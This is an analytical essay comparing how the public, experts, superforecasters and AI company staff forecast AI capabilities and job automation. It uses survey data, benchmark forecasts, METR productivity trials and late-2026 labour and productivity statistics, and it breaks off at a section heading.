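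Optimism about oneself is a serious rival explanation. People also tend to think they are less likely than others to fall ill or crash a car, which unseen tasks can't explain. Asking people about a job they used to do would help separate the two explanations. They know the work but no longer depend on it, so if they expect as little automation as the people who do it now, knowledge is probably the reason. Furman's estimate that ten people with AI could do most of what 35 did at his former White House office points towards optimism, but it is only one economist's view of one office.

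Motivated reasoning would also lower people's estimates of how much AI can automate their own jobs, because people don't want to believe that a machine can replace them. Yet in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, those who handed over the most work to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year and were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They evidently didn't need to believe that AI was weak to feel safe. However, these are enthusiastic users, and people whose jobs AI had made worse may have been less inclined to answer.

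What people want could also affect how they rate AI's abilities. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 about 14 kinds of workplace task, and found that people were more willing to have AI involved in the tasks they thought it did well. They may welcome AI because they think it is competent, or rate it as less competent where they don't want it, but the survey doesn't show which. The results are weak evidence against human projection, since 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research and only 44% thought so for service and support, which most people would find easier. However, some respondents may have understood "research" as looking things up.

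Lack of experience with advanced systems could also keep estimates low. The typical employee who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has never watched an agent work for hours on a project. But using a chatbot seems to change people's general outlook very little. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 80% of adults who had used one in the previous week expected a net loss of jobs, compared with 83% of all adults.

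### Why Anthropic's staff expect so much more

Anthropic's employees have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers, can often try models before release, and work at a company that has reorganised itself around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person had risen in programming, sales and contract processing. Employees now lack the time to check what the agents produce, because reading all of it would take even a non-technical employee half the working week.

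AI company staff have direct evidence that agents can do much of their kind of work. They also see agents fail every day, so a few impressive demonstrations don't explain their expectations.

But Anthropic's engineers do an unusual kind of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports an estimate that language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks. These occupations make up about 4% of US employment. If half of the people in them expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their job by 2030, as at Anthropic, they would account for two percentage points of the 5% of US workers who expect this, and only about 3% of other workers would need to agree. The difference between the groups could therefore come largely from their occupations, even if both groups judged their own work equally well. Comparing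 Anthropic's engineers with engineers elsewhere would show how much of the difference remains.

Among AI company staff, 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of the public. Occupation can't explain this gap, because the question isn't about anyone's own job. Staff access to unreleased models may explain part of it. People who expect AI to improve quickly are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and those who work there have money and pride invested in its success.

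Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes there may show what will happen elsewhere. This is reasonable for companies that mostly write software and documents, but hospitals and building firms differ from Anthropic in the work they do as well as in how much they use AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations adapt, many employers will take far longer than 18 months to follow.

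Most AI company employees also expected higher unemployment than most American workers did. Most employees expected the US rate to be above 12% in 2030, while most workers expected about 8% or less. The rate was 4.2% at the time. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. People may be generalising from their own job to the economy, in which case a famous proof would matter less to them than what AI recently did in their own work. Alternatively, a general belief in AI's power may raise both estimates.

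### Slower progress, according to the public

The public also expected slower progress than experts did in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

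The three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were similar. When the survey began, the best model could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts 3.4 and the public 3.

The public's answers imply that the length of task AI can handle would double in about eight months, and that each doubling after that would take more than seven years. The experts' answers imply about three years per doubling after 2026, and the superforecasters' less than two. These figures combine the medians of two separate questions, so they may not describe any particular person's views, but the public expected the recent trend to slow abruptly. METR, which runs the benchmark, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

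The public also changed its mind less. The institute twice asked how important AI would be to society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months the average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, by 0.20 among experts and by only 0.07, to 7.25, among the public. If impressive results had a particularly strong effect on people who know little about AI, the public's average should have risen the most. Perhaps, though, the public hadn't heard about the new results.

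The public expected less of AI than experts did, but was also more pessimistic about its effects. Only 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Glinka's *Who Fired You* cites a similar gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, where 73% of experts but 23% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs. The public's greater pessimism in such surveys is therefore not evidence that it expects faster automation.

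### The public was ahead of the experts in 2017

In 2017, non-experts expected more automation than specialists did. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 473 non-experts which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, and when computers would match a typical person in most professions.

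| Group | Occupations at risk, on average | Even chance of matching people in most professions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 36.5 of 70 | 2039 |
| AI researchers | 31.1 of 70 | 2061 |
| Robotics researchers | 29.0 of 70 | 2065 |

Walsh recruited his non-experts from readers of an article on the website The Conversation about Libratus, a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. They had read about a striking feat immediately before giving their forecasts, and they expected more automation than the experts did, as the salience explanation predicts.

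The article that described the poker match also discussed a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation. The questionnaire's list of 70 occupations came from that study, which had labelled 37 of them as at risk. The median number that the non-experts considered at risk was also 37, so the study may have influenced their answers more than the poker match did. They had also chosen to read about AI and fill in a questionnaire, and 85% had a degree, so they were not typical of the public. Randomly giving half of them an article without the poker match would have shown whether the match affected their answers.

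Walsh concluded that the public's expectations might need dampening, but his experts' forecasts now look like the ones that needed correcting, at least on capability. By 2023 the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave 2047 as the date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a much harder test than Walsh's. Expert forecasts had moved most of the way towards those of the poker readers. It is too early to know which group was closer on occupations, because those forecasts run until 2037.

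Comparing the 2017 and 2026 results can't show that the public has become more cautious, because Walsh asked self-selected readers about occupations, while a different sample answered the recent panel's questions about software tasks.

### Where the public may go too far

The American public expects AI capabilities to advance more slowly than specialists do, and the specialists' own forecasts have mostly been too low. People expect an average of 28% of their working time to be automated by 2030, so most do not expect full automation of their own work by then.

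If the public expects rapid full automation, that expectation is most likely to appear in predictions about other people's jobs. Large majorities, 83% in one survey, expect AI to reduce employment, although no large effect had appeared by late 2026. But most of the surveys measure only the direction of the change, so they count someone who expects AI to destroy slightly more jobs than it creates together with someone who expects nearly all work to disappear. When Anthropic asked for a number, most American workers chose an unemployment rate of about 8% or less. An 8% rate would mean job losses on the scale of a painful recession, but more than nine in ten people in the labour force would still be working.

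In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 70% of those who didn't use AI were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Salience could be part of the reason, since people who know AI only from the news hear about its successes and about layoffs but rarely see it make mistakes on ordinary tasks such as invoices. But people who use AI daily also tend to be early adopters with good jobs, who may worry less for that reason, and worry is a poor measure of what people expect to happen. Pollsters could learn more by asking people what share of their own job, and of the average job, they expect AI to be doing in a given year.

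## How forecasts of AI capability have scored

Recent forecasts of AI capability, made during a run of impressive feats, mostly turned out too low, which is the opposite of what would happen if such feats made people expect too much of AI. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against events and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress.

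Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI capabilities the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated them. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to expect too much, and Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast fairly well.

Even a delay of a year or less can mean that something took three times as long as promised. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something forecast to happen within five years could take 15. Leaders' remarks are also harder to score than a panel's answers, because the leaders choose what to predict.

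Three measures give an idea of how large the errors were: FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days; LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems; and METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate. The panel forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and later rounds of the same survey.

| Measure | Panel's median forecasts | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
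|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts 75% and public 50%, by 2030 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and public 3, by the end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

Todd wrote in October 2026, before these deadlines, which biases the count towards forecasts that were too low. AI can exceed a forecast for the end of 2026 before then, but we can't tell that a forecast was too high until the date arrives. Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue may still prove too high. But however the other questions turn out, the forecast of 75% for 2030 was much too low, since the figure had already reached 94% in 2026.

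### Earlier surprises

In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best model to reach about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress. This one large surprise seems to have been enough to correct him, since the results for his next forecasts, made in mid-2022 for the following July, fell near the middle of his ranges.

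The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Four of the AI questions that now have answers were about performance on tests. Three of these covered benchmarks, including MATH, and the fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes of the four questions a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached the Olympiad gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

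It is fairer to count the four outcomes as one big surprise for the superforecasters than as four, because the same advances in language models helped to produce all of them. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one chance in 32,000, but that calculation treats the outcomes as unrelated.

The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore need an explanation specific to AI, rather than general pessimism about technology.

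### Nearly right about 2025

Respondents to one survey did much better. The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict several measures for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
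| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI scored them after the deadline, so forecasts that were too high were as easy to detect as those that were too low. Epoch AI's test was therefore fairer than Todd's, and it showed much less underestimation.

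However, these forecasters were unusual, since the AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. So people who followed AI closely and expected dramatic change did not overestimate a year of benchmark progress. That doesn't make them right about 2030, because those who expected HLMI later scored about as well. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmark results are little help in predicting when machines will do all work.

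The survey could also be used to test for salience bias. While it was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Comparing forecasts made before and after this jump would show how much a striking result changed them, and whether it made them more accurate.

### How grading changes the verdict

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander judged that the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had got the pace of progress "just right". They had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and he counted six errors in each direction. Planned Obsolescence also considered the researchers fairly accurate, but noted that games and robotics had advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming faster.

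Alexander's verdict depended partly on the fact that he judged the forecasts in 2023. The researchers had expected AI to start proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. Nobody could mark that forecast wrong in 2023, but AI has since proved such theorems, 40 years early.

The forecasts in the 2022 round were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the researchers had predicted. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had placed between four and ten years away.

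Alexander suspects that people pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same answer whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 researchers owed some of their success to luck.

The number of problems in a test matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) soon after the experts had forecast 14%. A reader pointed out that the set then had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts had in effect expected two. The 53% in Todd's count would be eight problems.

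FrontierMath changed between the forecasts and the outcome. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a new version in June, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Models score higher on the new version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed. If most of these errors made the old test reject correct answers, no model could have scored much above 60% on it, and a forecast of 75% would have been wrong for that reason alone. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% therefore probably came from the corrections.

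The panel also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to do so, and experts gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. But the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many of the more sceptical forecasters gave this as a reason for doubting the early dates. Some of them may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded rather than what AI could do. This doesn't excuse every low forecast, since Todd gave the same question 7% and calls that estimate "woefully off".

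### Why forecasts ran low

One reason Todd gives is that forecasters expected AI to return to an older, slower trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, the length of task AI can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. When the panel made its forecasts in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Threefold annual growth would raise it to about 3.2 hours by the end of the year, and tenfold annual growth to about 7.5. The three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, close to what the older trend would produce.

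Expecting a slowdown was reasonable. The analysis that identified the faster trend also predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that share can't keep growing at the same rate. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. But the rule doesn't specify how many years of data to use, and in this case that choice changes the forecast by more than a factor of two.

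Todd's other reason is that people read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. Someone who thinks in equal steps expects 15% after another six months and 20% after a year. If the score is doubling every six months, it will instead reach 20% and then 40%. On a doubling scale, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

No score can double past 100%, so it helps to work with the odds of a correct answer. If *p* is the share of problems a model gets right, the odds are

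*p* / (1 − *p*)

When the odds double at each step, a score of 10% rises to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. This steady growth in the odds makes progress look slow at first and then sudden.

This mistake can't explain the FrontierMath forecasts by itself. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% in mid-2025, when the panel first forecast the score. Even a straight line through those two points passes 50% before the end of 2026 and 75% during 2027. The median expert did not expect 75% until the end of 2030, so the experts must also have expected progress to slow.

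Forecasts based on recent data can go out of date within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast about tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters expected the time horizon for such tasks to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes.

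### What a charge of bias can show

A forecast based on bad reasoning can still be accurate, because an error that raises an estimate can offset one that lowers it. Someone who saw a model set a record in mid-2025 and concluded from that alone that AI would solve nearly all of FrontierMath within 18 months would have made a more accurate forecast than most experts. The experts had better reasons for their forecasts, but their own errors made those forecasts too low.

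Finding that someone is biased affects how much weight their opinion deserves. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of full automation within ten years, then learns that a friend is certain of it. If the friend would feel certain whether or not it was coming, that certainty is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 20%. She should go lower only if people like her friend were certain more often when full automation was not coming than when it was.

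Sceptics can be biased too. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and had them answer with ranges they were 90% sure were right. For a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right, whatever happened. He saw the same overconfidence in people who expected mass unemployment and in people who thought AI was a fad.

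AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the mathematical progress that followed. According to Todd, the AI critic Gary Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus may have had good reasons, but anyone who now blames optimism like Schmidt's on hype should also ask why so many experts were too pessimistic.

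### Whether the salience explanation can still be wrong

Defenders of the salience explanation can reasonably reply to these low forecasts that benchmark scores don't test their claim, which is about the inference people make from impressive feats to automated work. People might underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still overestimate how many jobs it will take over.

A researcher at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators of AI progress, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict.

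Doing well on tests is also far from being able to do a whole job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. METR's test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge. Most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored automatically. In other work, METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

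But forecasters have also underestimated some measures of AI in ordinary use. Forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they did. The survey had given them a figure for OpenAI's revenue that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

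Forecasters also underestimated how much time people would spend working with AI, but they may have overestimated how fast it would grow. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. The panel's organisers had told them that the share in November 2024 was 2%, so they were expecting it to double. That 2% figure was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the midpoint of 4.1% is right, the share grew by about 40%.

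These measures track how much people use AI, which doesn't show how many people it replaces, since a company can pay for AI and keep all its staff. The salience explanation could therefore be correct even if revenue forecasts continue to be too low.

Defenders of this explanation may keep narrowing it to avoid refutation. If forecasts of capability prove too low, they can say that only adoption matters, and if adoption is fast, they can say that only full automation matters. To keep the explanation testable, they have to predict in advance that people who have just seen a famous AI feat will forecast more automation, and forecast it less accurately, than similar people who have not.

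Researchers could also score each person's capability forecasts and automation forecasts separately. The reply holds only if some people forecast too little capability and too much automation. If the people who underestimate benchmark results also underestimate automation, they are simply cautious about AI.

Defenders who make this reply give up the claim that feats make people expect too much of AI's abilities, so they can no longer use salience to dismiss the forecast that AI will soon do more tasks like those in the benchmarks. They can still apply it to unseen tasks, such as calming an angry customer, which benchmarks seldom include because they are hard to specify and mark. The long record of forecasts that were too low provides little evidence about those tasks.

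Early signs suggest that the explanation does not hold for the forecasters themselves. Todd reports that most of them, like him, did not expect AI to have large effects on employment by now, and it has not. They had seen the same feats as everyone else but did not conclude that machines were about to take over most work. Panel forecasters spend time on each question and have to give numbers, however, so other people may still draw that conclusion when they see a new proof in the headlines.

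## Forecasts of automation and what has happened to jobs

The leaders of AI companies have made bolder predictions about work than panel forecasters have, and some gave dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and in 12 months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

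He did not say whose code he meant, and whether his prediction came true depends on that. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that in January 2026 top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic said they had almost entirely automated their own coding. The 12-month prediction came true roughly on time for them, but not for programmers in general. In February 2026 METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub at about 4%. Other AI tools wrote additional code, and people often save AI's code under their own names, but the total can hardly have been close to 90%.

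OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did join software teams. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. Reviewing code took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

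Predictions about jobs are harder to score. Altman's warning that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear has no date. In May 2025 Amodei said that within one to five years AI could "displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". He also suggested that it could push unemployment to 10–20% (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The five years end in May 2030. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, and reaching 10% would take about ten million more unemployed people. Because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, a low rate in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

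His two figures are also hard to reconcile. Karger and colleagues class about a fifth of the US labour force as white-collar. If a third of those workers are in entry-level jobs and half of that third became unemployed, the national rate would rise by about 3.4 percentage points, to 7.4%. If the definition of white-collar work covered twice as many workers, the rate would reach about 11%. Unemployment of 20% would therefore require heavy job losses among experienced or manual workers too.

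### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest case of people expecting too much from AI at work is the METR experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools but believed they had saved time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

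For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Machine-learning experts predicted 62 minutes and economists 61. The programmers actually took 119 minutes, though they afterwards estimated 80.

Overlooked tasks can explain only part of this, because the programmers knew their projects intimately and still expected AI to help. But the outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, though they had read a detailed description of the study, as one would expect if outsiders overlook more of a job. The researchers thought such optimism was unsurprising, given the impressive benchmark results of the time and earlier studies that found large gains on simple artificial tasks. They also warned that their result did not apply to future models or to other kinds of work.

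That warning was wise. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, and has since tried several other methods.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | With AI and without | 19% more time (range: 2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, returning programmers | With AI and without | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
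| Second trial, new programmers | With AI and without | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Work records of seven METR staff, January 2026 | Actual time and an AI model's estimate of the time without AI | 1.5 to 13 times as fast |
| Survey of 349 technical workers, February–April 2026 | Their own estimates | 3 times as fast, 1.4 to 2 times as valuable |
| Pilot experiment, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

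The second trial probably understates the benefit of AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues call its data unreliable, mainly because more programmers than before refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

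For example, suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30 of the same length. The average saving is 21.5%, but if programmers submit only the 70 tasks with the smaller saving, the trial will measure 5%.

Self-reports, by contrast, probably overstate the gains from AI. METR's (2026) analysis of work records relies on an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and covers only tasks on which staff chose to use Claude Code. In its survey, METR (2026) asked about value as well as speed, because people use AI to do work that was not worth doing before. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs one. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more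 times as valuable. METR could inspect public results from two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

The survey respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. They may have been right, since they were different people from the trial's participants and did different work, but the trial is a good reason to distrust such memories.

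The November pilot avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task, which was to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure its full benefit. I can't confidently draw a single number from the table, but the direction of AI's effect on speed has almost certainly reversed since early 2025.

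### Jobs and productivity in late 2026

Faster programming has not yet obviously changed national job statistics. HRD America reports that in November 2026 unemployment was 4.0% and the economy lost 6,000 jobs, far too few to distinguish from no change. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

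The layoffs average about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. If none of the 208,000 people had found other work, they would have added about 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate, less than the margin of error in a single month's figure. The count may be too high, because a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, or too low, because companies that stop hiring graduates have no layoffs to announce.

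There is some evidence of a fall in hiring, which would affect young people first. Tawil cites a Stanford study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI, so the decline may have another cause. The national unemployment rate can't confirm or rule out such a decline. If these young workers make up 1% of the labour force, losing 16% of their jobs would raise the rate by at most 0.16 percentage points.

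Productivity is a better test of large-scale automation, because it would rise even if every worker replaced by a machine found another job. If machines took over a tenth of all working hours within a year and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen by 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its range for the past two years, so automation on that scale has not happened. Ordinary fluctuations could hide a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

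These figures are strong evidence against the prediction that most jobs would be gone by now, but they cover only the AI that firms had already put to use, so they are weak evidence about jobs in 2030.

### Economists who expect capable AI and an ordinary economy

Karger and colleagues asked forecasters how advances in AI capabilities would affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then made economic forecasts, both overall and assuming each scenario.

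In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
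|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual growth to 2030, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2030, overall | 61% | 61.1% | 62% | 62% |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, rapid AI progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected that even if AI could do everything the rapid scenario describes, more than half of adults would still be in the labour force 20 years later, meaning that they had a job or were looking for one. In 2025, 62.6% of adults were. Comparing its rapid and slow scenarios, the study attributes roughly ten million lost jobs to AI by 2050. Economists also expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 under rapid progress, according to a summary of the study. Most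 Anthropic employees expected more than 12%.

These economists accepted much of premise 3 for the sake of argument and firmly rejected premise 4. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they most often pointed to electricity and other technologies that were slow to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. They disagreed about 2050 mostly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how capable it would become.

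The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. Combining their individual ranges gives about a one-in-seven chance that, under rapid progress, fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it. All the respondents answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Economists may also rely too heavily on what AI can do at the time of the forecast. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil criticises a well-known estimate by Daron Acemoglu for this. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on those tasks fall by 15%, they become about 17.6% more productive, and the whole economy becomes about 0.8% more productive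 over ten years. With the same formula, if AI could affect 60% of tasks and automating 80% of those were profitable, the gain would be over 8%. Erdil objects that the 20% and 23% figures describe the AI of a few years ago, and that AI ten years later will do many things it cannot do now.

### Following the payments

Hanson suggests comparing how much people pay for AI with how much they pay human workers, because he wants a measure that doesn't depend on how impressive AI looks. This ratio rises when businesses pay for a program that processes invoices, but not when AI produces an impressive proof that earns nothing.

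In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil arrives at a similar measure by asking which trend people are extrapolating when they say AI will soon do all remote work. He suspects they have in mind a general sense of "intelligence" or "impressiveness", and points out that nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most jobs. Extending the slow decline in workers' share of US income would put full automation a century or more away. He considers revenue the most reliable guide.

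To use it, he needs an estimate of the revenue from fully automating remote work. US workers receive about 60% of national output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowers this to $20 trillion.

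By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, according to Todd. That is 0.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion, so by this measure AI has barely begun to replace remote workers.

But the ratio depends on price as well as on the amount of work AI does. If AI did every remote job for a tenth of the salary, replacing all remote workers would bring in only $2 trillion, and AI revenue would already be 5% of that. Some of the revenue also comes from things people would never have paid a worker to do, such as chatting for fun, which makes the ratio too high.

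### From Nvidia's revenue to a date

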